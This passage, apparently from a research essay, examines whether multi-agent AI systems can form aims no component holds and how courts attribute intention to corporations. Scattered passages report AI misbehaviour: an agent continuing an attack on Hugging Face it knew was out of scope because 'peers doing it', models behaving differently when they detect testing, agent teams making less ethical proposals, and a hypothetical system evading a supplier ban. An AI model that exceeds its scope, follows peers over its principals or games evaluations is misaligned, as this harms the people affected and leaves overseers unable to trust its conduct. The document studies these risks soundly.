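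The prompts had a clearer effect on the kind of coordination. Agents with personas settled into more consistent individual habits, such as guessing lower than the others, and the instruction to think about other agents strengthened this. The combined behavior of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. But adding a third agent barely improved on the prediction from the best pair, so Riedl concludes that the stability came from agents aligning with the group's total, not from complicated three-way arrangements. The groups with the extra instruction didn't win significantly more often than the others. Groups using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

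If these measurements are right, a team can contain coordination that isn't present in any one member. But Riedl had told every agent to hit the target, so the team developed a new division of labour without developing a new aim. He warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy. The staircase light supports his warning, since its two switches are perfectly synergistic but have no aim.

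Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about relevant outcomes. They point out that perfectly cloned parts can supply only redundant information. A team of copies could still show emergence, because different prompts and histories can make the copies behave differently. Their point suggests that a designer who wants several copies to contribute more than one would has to make them differ in some way.

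Their proposal leaves the analyst to decide what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and how far ahead to predict it. They also distinguish detecting synergy from identifying its cause and from being able to control it. Someone looking for an aim would need at least evidence about causes, because a statistical pattern in what a team did can't show what it would have done if somebody had obstructed it.

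### Making unreliable components reliable together

Shen and colleagues' teams behaved worse than their members would have alone, but Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that the right structure can make a team behave better, as auditing and peer review are supposed to do in human institutions. His example is a writing system built from Claude 4.5 models. A Composer drafts a text from source documents, a Corroborator checks each claim against the sources, and a Critic, which can't open the sources, judges whether the text is clear and does what the user asked for. The Composer revises the draft until the Corroborator accepts it and the Critic gives it about 85 out of 100.

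The system completed 69% of its 474 tasks. The Corroborator flagged unsupported claims in 52% of the drafts it checked. On the 98 tasks with a full set of scores, the Critic's scores rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

In one case, a user asked for a summary of the themes in a literature review, but the source was only a list of search results. The Composer invented some themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. The Composer's second attempt, a request for clarification, also failed. Its third was an honest bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28. In its fourth, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored this attempt at 85.

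The components had the aim of honesty from the start, and the structure made it harder for one of them to abandon it. Waites describes the refusal as neither instructed nor individually incentivised, which would make it a candidate for an aim that no component had. But the Composer's instructions forbid fabrication, the Corroborator's whole job is to catch it, and the Critic scored the refusal higher than the bibliography.

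There is also little evidence so far that the structure caused the improvement. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent or a differently organised team. Nobody outside the system systematically checked the Corroborator's verdicts. It accepted about half the drafts, but that doesn't show its verdicts were accurate, since random verdicts could produce the same rate. The Critic gave the marks, and the Composer was revising its drafts to satisfy the Critic's comments. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under close human direction. Waites acknowledges most of these limits and calls for controlled experiments.

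Both sets of teams restricted what each agent could see, but this seems to have helped in one case and done harm in the other. A plausible explanation is that a consultant who objected could only send emails, which the others were free to ignore, whereas the Corroborator can stop a draft. This power is similar to the veto described earlier, and ordinary program code enforces it. Giving one of the consultants the power to stop a proposal would be a simple way to test this explanation.

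### An experiment that could find a new aim

None of these experiments tested whether a system had an aim that none of its components had. To test this, researchers would need to specify the aim in advance, then show that the system pursues it despite obstacles and that no component does.

Suppose four language models run a shop's paper supply. One forecasts sales, another negotiates with suppliers, a third manages the storeroom and a fourth watches the budget. Nobody has told them how much paper to keep, but in some early trials the stock keeps returning to about 600 boxes. The researchers write down their prediction that the system will keep the stock at that level, then run new trials to distinguish three explanations for the pattern.

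| Test | If 600 is a side effect | If one agent aims at 600 | If only the system aims at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 200 boxes and close the usual supplier | Stock doesn't reliably return to 600 | Stock returns to 600 | Stock returns to 600 |
| Give each agent control of the whole supply in turn | No agent restores 600 | One agent restores 600 | No agent restores 600 |
| Replace each agent's incoming messages with messages from other trials | No agent steers towards 600 | One agent still steers towards 600 | No agent steers towards 600 |

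The first test needs many different obstacles, including some the designers never considered. Otherwise, the stock might return to 600 merely because the forecaster always orders more and the storeroom manager always cancels some. If 600 is only the point where their efforts balance, slowing one of them down should probably shift the level, whereas a system aiming at 600 would make up for the slow agent.

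In the second test, each agent needs the information and tools that the others had. Otherwise, it might fail to restore the stock because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the aim. But giving an agent the whole task can also change what it considers, as it did for the single consultants. The researchers should therefore test the agents in their usual roles as well, for instance by giving each one an easy way to bring the stock back to 600 and seeing whether it does so. They should also put the same choices to the underlying model with no role, and repeat the trials with a mixture of models, in case one model has a built-in tendency to favor round numbers or full shelves.

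The third test turns Riedl's shuffling into an intervention. He rearranged records of finished games, whereas here the agents are still running and can respond. Each agent receives realistic messages that have nothing to do with the current state of the shop. If the system's recovery depends on communication between agents, the recovery should stop.

The researchers would have to repeat all of this many times on the same system, because a small effect pooled over hundreds of different teams wouldn't show that any particular team has an aim. A positive result would support the claim that the system has an aim. To support the claim that it also has an intention, they would need to find what keeps the system committed to 600 boxes from week to week, perhaps a running summary that all the agents read and add to. They could change the figure there and see whether the buying changed too. They would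 also have to check how the figure got there, because an agent that had deliberately written "keep 600 boxes" would have had the intention first.

Finding such a system by chance might take a long time. Researchers could learn sooner whether one is possible by building the candidate described earlier, whose goal comes from a vote on separate reasons and stays hidden from the models that do the work. The researchers would then create obstacles that the code wasn't written to handle. If the system still reached its goal and none of those models had worked out what the goal was, it would have passed the hardest part of the test.

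## How the law finds intention in a corporation

Courts have to work out from documents and witnesses whether a company intended what it did, because they can't rerun its decisions with a supplier missing or a figure changed. Judges and legislators have developed three main methods for this, which give different answers when no employee had the whole intention.

Suppose a gym chain's memberships become very hard to cancel. The web manager removes the online cancellation form because it keeps breaking, so members have to phone. The staffing manager closes the phone line at five o'clock to save on wages. The finance manager makes every membership renew automatically because late payments create paperwork. Members with daytime jobs keep paying for gyms they no longer use. If intentionally obstructing cancellations is an offence, a court deciding whether the chain has committed it could look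 for one person whose mind counts as the company's, add up what the employees knew, or find an intention in the company's systems and culture.

### One person whose mind is the company's

In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, had to decide whose failings counted as Tesco's own. A poster at a Tesco shop advertised a washing powder at a shilling off. When the discounted packets sold out, an assistant refilled the shelf with full-price ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book without checking that shelf. A pensioner paid the full price and complained.

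Nobody had meant to mislead him, and the offence didn't require intention. But Tesco had a defence if someone else was at fault and the company itself had taken all reasonable care, so the Lords had to decide whether Clement's carelessness was Tesco's own. Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind and must act through people. When the right person acts, he acts *as* the company rather than as its agent, and "his mind is the mind of the company". The right people are normally the directors, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, along with anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of its work. Clement wasn't one of them, since a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between him and the board. His failings were therefore not Tesco's, and Tesco won.

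This method can't find an intention that no member has, because it works by finding a member who has it. No senior person at the gym chain set out to obstruct cancellations, so under this method the chain didn't intend to obstruct them.

Large companies are hard to convict even when somebody in them has a guilty mind. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to reinstate fraud charges against Barclays because the bank's board had not given its chief executive and finance director full authority over the deals behind the charges.

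Parliament has since widened the range of people whose crimes count as the organisation's. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, which took effect on 29 June 2026, a company or partnership is guilty of an offence if a senior manager commits it while using real or apparent authority, with a narrow exception for some conduct that takes place wholly abroad. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who has a significant role in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running them. According to the National Law Review's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the section extends the rule from specified economic crimes to criminal offences generally, and the older "directing mind" test survives alongside it.

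The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), thinks this could include regional managers and senior finance staff. It notes that by July 2026 prosecutors had brought no proceedings under the 2023 version of the rule, so nobody yet knows how far down a company's hierarchy courts will apply it.

All three gym managers might qualify under the new rule, but one of them must still have committed the offence, with any intention it requires. A court can consider more people's states of mind than before, but it can't combine them to find that intention.

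The rule can also make a company guilty of something it didn't intend. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the example of a senior manager who diverts the company's money into his own account. The company could be guilty of the fraud even though it is the victim. American law avoids this result by requiring that the employee meant to benefit the company. In Britain the company would have to rely on prosecutors, who could decide that such a case is not in the public interest.

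### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes pooled the knowledge of several employees and attributed it to the company. The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank didn't file the reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew them all.

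The appeals court approved this instruction. Companies split duties among employees, so a company that could know only what a single employee knew might escape a duty by dividing it up. This risk is a good reason to hold the bank responsible for combining its information, but a weaker reason to think that the bank had actually combined it.

The offence also required the bank to have broken the rules wilfully. The jury could find wilfulness if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, but not simply by adding up innocent states of mind.

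Later courts have been reluctant to go further. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a federal appeals court held that whether a company's statement was fraudulent depends on the state of mind of the officials who made or approved it, not on its employees' combined knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court set aside a verdict against a government contractor because the instructions allowed the jury to infer a guilty state of mind by combining what different people innocently knew, even if those people had never been in contact.

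The gym chain shows why this reluctance is reasonable. The web manager knows that members can cancel only by phone. The staffing manager knows that nobody answers after five, and a receptionist knows that most members work until six. Together these facts imply that most members will struggle to cancel. But the managers' purposes were to stop the form breaking, save wages and reduce paperwork. Obstructing cancellations isn't one of these purposes and doesn't follow from combining them.

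Anyone who learns the facts can combine them, including a prosecutor who reads the files two years later, but a purpose has to guide the company when it acts. Pettit's worker-owned company had a procedure for turning separate judgments into a decision it could act on. At the gym chain, nobody combined the facts until the case came to court, so the combination can't have guided what the chain did.

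Australia's Criminal Code lets a court find a company negligent by adding up the conduct of any number of its employees, even if no individual employee was negligent. It has no matching rule for intention. The difference makes sense because negligence means falling short of a standard, and several people can together fall short of it without any of them intending anything.

### Reading intention from systems and culture

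The Code attributes intention to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by pointing to the board or a senior manager, or by proving that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or failed to maintain one that required compliance. Culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, so the prosecutor doesn't need to find a guilty director or senior manager.

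These routes can all establish the "intention" that the offence requires, but they cover very different situations. A company that directs its staff to obstruct cancellations has that aim. One that tolerates long queues on the phone line may not care whether they obstruct cancellations, and one that failed to create a better culture may never have considered the matter. Prosecutors have seldom relied on these provisions, so courts have had little occasion to say how to distinguish tolerance from purpose.

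The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has a more developed theory, which she calls "systems intentionality". In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that a company has no natural mind, so it acts purposefully through its systems of conduct, policies and practices. In her view, those systems both reveal the company's state of mind and constitute it. The theory resembles French's account of internal decision structures, but Bant gives as much weight to unwritten habits as to formal rules.

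She compares a company's procedures to a cake recipe. Someone who follows the recipe shows that they intend to bake a cake, and nobody has to read their mind to see it. The cook still intends to bake the cake if a food processor does the mixing or a carer beats the eggs. The carer might even follow the steps out of spite, wrongly believing that they will ruin the cake, without changing what the cook intends. In the same way, the thoughts of an employee who just carries out a procedure are often irrelevant to what the company intends.

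Suppose the cook claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. This could be a mistake, and Bant would let the cook prove it, for instance by showing that the food processor had broken down. But if the cook produces pancakes every week and changes nothing, we would naturally conclude that the cook means to make them. Similarly, a court should consider what a company's system does over time, including the steps it leaves out and how the company responds to complaints. On this approach, Tesco's full-price washing powder looks like a mistake, because the company had procedures for removing misleading posters and somebody failed to follow them.

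Bant argues that a system always involves a general intention, because people set up systems to coordinate what they do. Whether the company specifically intended a particular result depends on the details of the system. She also presumes that a company knows the critical features of its own system, because all the steps are unlikely to fit together by accident, and she puts the burden of proving a mistake on the company.

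The presumption is fair where somebody designed the steps to fit together. It is harder to defend for practices that developed without a plan, which Bant also wants to include. The gym chain's three rules work together perfectly to stop people leaving, but only by accident. The more loosely a court defines a "system", the less it can infer about purpose from the fact that one exists.

What the chain does next would be better evidence. If it learns that thousands of members can't cancel and changes nothing, this shows that it tolerates the obstacle, perhaps because the obstacle is profitable. But suppose a regulator makes it restore the online form, and within a month it also requires members to post a signed letter. When the regulator bans the letter, the chain requires a visit in person. A company that keeps replacing the obstacle is behaving purposively, though by then somebody there has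 probably noticed what the new rules are for.

### What the High Court of Australia decided

Bant's theory reached Australia's highest court in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered online courses that students could pay for with government loans. The College used recruiters, who had reasons to sign up people who would never study. As safeguards, staff phoned new students to check that they really wanted to enrol, and the College withdrew students who hadn't engaged with the course before the date they would become liable for the debt. The consumer regulator's case concerned the removal of these two safeguards, according to *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore. *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, by another law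 firm, Johnson Winter Slattery, reports that the College claimed about $54 million for unwitting or unsuitable students.

The Court upheld the finding that the College had acted unconscionably, a breach of consumer law but not a crime. Two of the seven judges reasoned as Bant recommends. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems" and that systems are inherently purposive. Justice Edelman wrote that a court can establish a company's state of mind from its system without first finding a responsible individual whose mental state it can attribute to the company.

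In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article for general readers, Bant says that the High Court endorsed her model. She is more careful in her longer article, where she names Gordon and Edelman, argues that two other judges accepted the relevant part of Gordon's reasoning, and concedes that the endorsement was partial and limited to the issues in the case.

Bant argues that the College must have known why it had the safeguards, and that it therefore removed them only to profit from unwitting and unsuitable students. This is persuasive, because those were the students the safeguards kept out. If the extra income could come only from them, enrolling them was the College's means of making money, not a side effect. The inference would be weaker if the phone calls had also lost the College many suitable students who happened not to answer.

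The case is less useful for deciding whether a company can intend what none of its people intends, because the Court also upheld a finding that the College's acting chief executive had been knowingly concerned in the breach. At least one senior person therefore knew a good deal about what the change would do. Under the judges' reasoning, a court could find a corporate intention even without such a person.

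### Automated decisions

Bant extends the theory to software, which she regards as one more part of a company's system. She insists that the agent is the company using the software, not the code, which has no autonomy. A court can use the program's default settings, its limits and the choices it offers to work out what the company wanted. She suggests that the same reasoning could apply to Robodebt, an automated scheme in which the Australian government wrongly demanded money from people who had received welfare payments.

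Bant and Edelman disagree about how a company makes a system its own. Edelman referred to systems that a company builds with the authority of the senior people who control it. Bant thinks this could bring back the search for one responsible person, and would let companies profit from long-standing malpractice that their executives had avoided noticing. She would count a practice as the company's if the company had in fact adopted it, for example by training staff in it or paying bonuses for it.

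The difference would matter if, after a few months, the agents in a company's purchasing system began misleading suppliers about rival offers. Senior managers had approved the system but not the deception. On Edelman's wording, a court would have to decide whether the lies arose out of what the company had authorised. On Bant's, it could ask whether the company had seen the messages, kept the savings and changed nothing. Either way, the court would be looking for the company's intention, and it could reach a verdict without deciding whether the software had an intention, or whether that intention belonged to a single agent or to the whole system.

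Singapore's Court of Appeal took a different approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that set its own prices. In 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with almost no offers to buy or sell. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such situations and sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

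Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the price as a precaution and hadn't expected that anyone would pay it only by mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

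Like Lord Reid, the majority looked for the person whose mind was behind the action, here the software's action. This worked because the program followed fixed rules and one man had written the relevant part. A system built from several language models may have hundreds of developers, and perhaps none of them considered anything like the disputed transaction. Lord Mance's test would still work for such a system because it doesn't require finding anyone who knew. For the same reason, its result wouldn't show that the program or its owner knew anything.

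### What a legal finding of intent proves

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should openly treat legal intent as a tool for deciding when a promise binds, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk. They say it was never simply a report of somebody's inner state. On this view, a court should ask whether it has good reason to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as enforcing a contract.

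Gervais and Nay's examples show how much legal intent can differ from ordinary intention. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he was joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. American laws on electronic commerce let a program form contracts without human review, and the decision to use the program supplies the intent. In tort law, someone can "intend" a harm by being substantially certain that it will follow. By that standard, Anscombe's man who keeps pumping poisoned water intends the deaths, although he only foresees them. Gervais and Nay describe the pooling of employees' knowledge as an "explicit legal fiction", which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organisations accountable.

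Gervais and Nay don't want AI systems to become legal persons. They separate status (whether something has rights and can be sued) from attribution (who is responsible for its conduct), and they attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it. To show that such systems behave in ways that courts already treat as signs of intent, they told an AI agent to build a small web server and put obstacles in its way, including missing software, blocked files and settings that became corrupted partway through. They present the results as evidence that AI agents keep pursuing a goal through such failures. The results bear on whether an agent has an aim, but the researchers gave this agent its aim, so the experiment can't show that a system acquired an aim none of its components had.

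Their account describes what courts do accurately, and it implies that a verdict can't settle the philosophical dispute. If judges ascribe intent in order to place liability where it will do some good, then a finding that a company intended something is evidence about where liability belongs. Lord Reid called the company's personality a fiction, and Edelman wrote that courts treat the company "as though" its system were a natural person. Neither needed to claim that the company had a mental state. An acquittal doesn't settle the dispute either, since Tesco's depended on Clement's place in the hierarchy.

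The evidence in a case can still be more informative than the verdict. A court can order a company to hand over emails about why it dropped a safeguard, what it expected to happen and what it did when complaints arrived. Outside researchers rarely get such records. Someone asking whether the gym chain had an aim of its own would learn more from the minutes of the meeting after the online form came back than from the judge's conclusion about intent.

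## Assessing components, outputs or both

Courts usually examine a company after something has gone wrong, but anyone deciding whether to switch on a composite system has to judge it beforehand. The obvious choices are to test the components or what the whole system does.

Testing components separately saves work, partly because many systems share components. Once a laboratory has measured how readily a language model lies, everyone who builds on that model can use the result. Separate testing also takes fewer trials. If each of three components can face ten kinds of situation, an engineer can cover them all with 30 tests, whereas testing every combination in the assembled system would take 1,000. When a component fails, the engineer also knows which one to repair.

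But a system can be unsound even when its components are sound. Shen and colleagues found that teams made less ethical proposals than the same model working alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which groups of 24 copies of one model had to settle on one of two words. The researchers measured which word the model favoured before it had any memory of the game. For some pairs of words, the groups tended to agree on the other one.

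Changes meant to make the components safer can even make the group worse. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations of groups of agents in 16 languages. When more agents had instructions to be safe, groups behaved better in English but worse in Japanese, where the agents with those instructions were the main source of the harm. Groups improved in eight languages and got worse in the other eight, so the instructions did not reliably make them safer. The result for any single language needs repeating, because chance could produce an even split if the instructions made no real difference.

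### What outputs leave open

Testing the whole system avoids this problem, because its output is what reaches suppliers, customers and patients. An outsider can do it without seeing the code or having a theory about which states count as intentions. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, point out that good effects from each component need not add up to good effects overall. They conclude that assessors must judge the effects of the system as a whole, in light of its goal.

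An output doesn't show why the system produced it. Suppose a shop has banned a supplier called Crown for not paying its workers, and its purchasing system orders from Crown anyway. Someone may have mistakenly recorded Crown as approved, and the system chose it because it was the cheapest. Or one module may have flagged the ban, but nothing in the code acted on the flag. Or the system might aim to buy from Crown. The order looks the same in each case, but the explanations predict different behaviour if an engineer changes part of the system.

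| What the engineer does | If the order was an accident | If the system dropped the ban | If the system aims to buy from Crown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects any error in Crown's record | Orders stop | Orders continue | Orders continue |
| Adds a cheaper supplier | The system switches | The system switches | The system stays with Crown |
| Leaves the record alone but lets the module that checks bans block orders | Orders continue | Orders stop | The system looks for a way round, such as a reseller |

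A thousand past orders might fit all three explanations equally well if Crown had been the cheapest supplier throughout.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, adds that people can call almost any harm "unintended" if they decide what a system was supposed to do only after seeing the result. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have done what its users wanted, even if transformers later caused severe harm. Großmann therefore thinks assessors should set the standard in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. For the purchasing system, assessors would write down the ban on Crown before looking at the orders.

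### Examining the decision procedure as well

An assessor who tests both the components and the output can still be unable to explain the output. In the purchasing system that votes on reasons, each module's answers imply that the system should not order, yet it orders. A premise-based procedure would explain this, but so would a programming error that turned every majority "no" into an order, or a line of code that ignored the modules and reordered whenever stock fell below 20 boxes.

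These explanations also make different predictions. Suppose the engineer changes module A's vote on the supplier from yes to no. Under the premise-based procedure, the order stops, as it would if she changed any other yes on a premise. Under either of the rival explanations, the order still goes out. She can't tell which will happen from the modules' verdicts and the system's output alone, because she also needs to know the rule that connects them.

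In principle, enough testing would reveal the rule without anyone reading the code. Three modules that each answer three yes-or-no questions can vote in 512 ways, and an engineer who ran the code on all 512 would know exactly what it does. But she would still be examining the decision procedure, only more slowly than by reading it. Five modules that each answer ten questions can vote in about a quadrillion ways, so reading the code is more practical.

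Often nobody can read the rule directly, because much of it lies in how language models respond to one another. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, using 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents built on the same model acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read the application and whatever the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers varied the order of the agents, for which there are 24 possibilities. With a small model, approval rates ranged from 67% to over 95%. Rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

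The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Bajaj and colleagues also report a range of 59 percentage points for small models, and for large models they report 14 points in one place and more than 21 in another. Changing the order also changes which agent has the last word, so the experiment doesn't separate the first agent's influence from the last agent's authority. Keeping the last agent fixed and rearranging the other three would separate the two. Still, even the smallest of these figures would matter a great deal to a loan applicant, and testing the agents individually could not have predicted it.

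Bajaj and colleagues go too far when they claim that safety depends on how the agents interact and not on the models. They also tried a version in which four agents judged each application independently and a fifth combined their verdicts. This system approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores when it used the small model, and 75% when it used a much larger one. The results depended on the components, the procedure and how the two worked together.

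### A sequence of tests

An engineer who wants to explain a composite system's decision could start with the tests that are easiest to run and do more only if those don't explain it.

She would begin by asking each module of the purchasing system for its answers on the three premises and, in a separate request, whether it would place the order. If one module would place the order and has the power to do so, the decision may be that module's. If they all answer no, there is a conflict to explain. This takes only a few requests per module, but models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. In an experiment Großmann cites, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on descriptions of safety evaluations, and the models then refused harmful requests more often in such evaluations. Questions taken from the shop's real records would make a test harder to recognise.

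The next step is to observe the whole system in ordinary use, recording the data, the votes and the orders. If the system always does what most of its modules vote for, nothing yet suggests a separate aim. If it sometimes doesn't, she can find those orders in the log. Observation takes little effort per order but a long time when the behaviour is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100 orders, she must watch about 300 orders, and about 30,000 if it happens once in 10,000.

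She would then change one component or rule at a time and run the same case again. If replacing majority voting with a veto stops the order, the voting rule was necessary for it. If a change makes no difference, she can't conclude that the part is irrelevant. Suppose five modules vote and every premise passes by four to one. No single changed vote would stop the order, even though the votes determine it. Changing two parts at once would reveal this, but a system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs, and testing larger combinations soon becomes impractical. The number of possible sequences of agents also grows quickly. Testing every sequence of Bajaj and colleagues' four agents on all their applications takes 138,240 decisions, and ten agents can be arranged in over 3.6 million sequences. In a large system she would have to test a sample, beginning with the parts she suspects.

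If the system still seems to be pursuing something, she would block its usual route. If it stops, she has found no aim. If it keeps finding other routes, she would have to repeat the test on the components to see whether one of them has the same aim. This is the most expensive step, because she needs either a realistic simulated market or real suppliers who agree to turn orders down.

Blocking can also be dangerous, since a capable system may find a route that nobody wanted, so engineers should run such trials where the system can't reach anyone outside. Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This agent recognised what the group was doing and went along with it, so the attack is not a clear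 example of an aim that no component had.

Finally, before a new set of trials, the engineer would write down and compare what she expects if one module is driving the purchases, if the votes and the code explain everything, and if the system aims to have paper in stock. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one. For the purchasing system that deletes its votes, the voting rule predicts the order, the effect of changing a vote and the failure to respond to a refusal, so saying that the system also wants paper adds nothing. For the version that keeps "500 boxes by Friday" on file, the voting rule predicts the first order but not the search for another supplier, so the explanation has to include the stored target. The comparison takes little work beyond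 running the trials, provided that she makes each prediction precise enough for the results to contradict it.

### Scoring how far a system acts as if it intends

Few regulators could run all these tests on every system. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a simpler measure, the Functional Intentionality Test, which depends only on behaviour. It has five dimensions, which they draw from American case law and from philosophers such as Bratman and Anscombe:

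- Purpose (*P*) is how firmly the system keeps to a goal when someone tries to distract or redirect it.
- Foresight (*F*) is how well it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- Volition (*V*) is how far it starts tasks without a prompt.
- Temporal commitment (*T*) is how well its plans survive delays and interruptions.
- Coherence (*C*) is how well its actions fit its goals and its stated reasons.

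An evaluator scores the system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions (*P*, *F*, *V*, *T* and *C*) and averages the scores. The system is at level 0 if the average is below 1, level 1 from 1, level 2 from 2, level 3 from 3 and level 4 from 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend stricter oversight at higher levels. In their hypothetical example, a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0. At that level, they suggest requiring a lawyer to approve important clauses and limiting how much the system carries over from one draft to the next.

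Outsiders can apply the test without access to the code, and it covers systems with several agents. But weighting all features equally can hide the one that matters most to whether a system has an intention. The scores below are invented but reasonable for the two versions of the purchasing system.

| | Deletes its votes | Keeps the target on file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1 | 2 |
| Foresight | 1 | 1 |
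| Volition | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal commitment | 0 | 3 |
| Coherence | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Level | 1 | 1 |

Both versions are at level 1, although only the second has anything that commits it to getting the paper. Chiappetta and Mahari would report the separate scores along with the level, and those show the difference. But the scores measure how firmly a system pursues a goal, not which goal it pursues. Two systems could have identical scores even if one tried to save the shop money and the other tried to buy from Crown.

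An evaluator could also score each component and compare those scores with the score for the whole. A system at level 3 whose components were all at level 1 would be worth investigating, but the gap might arise only because the separate components lacked memory or tools. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal. They don't know how often human scorers would agree, and they warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI agents, already uses their definition of intentionality, but that doesn't show that the scores are reliable.

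### One unit from outside, many from inside

Boer and Sileno (2018) argue in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that the same system can be one thing from outside and many from inside. Customers see a company as a single business, for example, while its staff see departments and roles. Boer and Sileno use the outside view to interpret what a system does and the inside view to design it. They note that the law already takes the outside view in one respect, because it places obligations on the provider or deployer of an AI system as a single legal entity, whatever the system contains. They have since revised the chapter to cover agents built on language models.

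This division is sensible, but it doesn't show when a system that appears unified really is. Boer and Sileno observe that the software connecting a language model to its memory and tools can hide a long chain of components behind one interface. A customer who sees only the interface may attribute to the whole system an intention that belongs to one component, or to none. Boer and Sileno think it makes no practical difference whether ascribed beliefs and intentions literally exist. This is true for someone who only wants to predict next week's orders, but an engineer who needs to stop the orders has to find the state that produces them.

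Boer and Sileno also argue that a component can't properly check another if both use the same model and see the same material. They cite a study by Xu, Li and Jiang in which job applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist if they wrote their CVs with the same language model the recruiter used. A model may likewise be too lenient when it grades the outputs of a composite system that contains a copy of it, so an independent model or a person should do at least some of the grading.

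Other researchers want to train groups of agents directly towards a shared standard. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses an objective called "Collective Agency", which has four parts: knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Power means the capacity to carry out intentions, and vitality means the capacity to adapt and grow. Such broad terms are difficult to test. A group that became better at carrying out its intentions would gain in power whether or not those intentions were good, so the assessment depends heavily on how evaluators measure benevolence.

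Großmann objects that aligning a group only moves the problem up a level. If aligned agents can form a misaligned group, then aligned groups can presumably cause harm when they deal with people, companies and other groups. Großmann is right that safety at one level doesn't guarantee safety at another, but that doesn't make tests of groups pointless. An engineer who knows that strong beams can make a weak bridge tests the bridge as well as the beams, even though these tests don't measure the bridge's effect on the town's traffic. Großmann also concedes that none of the experiments on misaligned groups established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

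### Whether the makers are still responsible

If a composite system intends harm, its makers might blame the system and deny their own responsibility. According to an article on AIhub, describing a system's independence as moral agency helps people deflect responsibility in this way. But having an intention requires much less than being morally responsible. A dog can intend to take a sausage, for example, and its owner still has to pay for it. Chiappetta and Mahari's title is also a good reply to such makers, because a stored target that persists through refusals and interruptions is usually there by design.

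Cases in which everyone seems to have been careful are harder. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares them with corporate disasters such as the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry blamed sloppy procedures throughout the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. He thinks people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Since these people may all have acted diligently, their combined responsibility may be less than a person would bear for doing the same thing.

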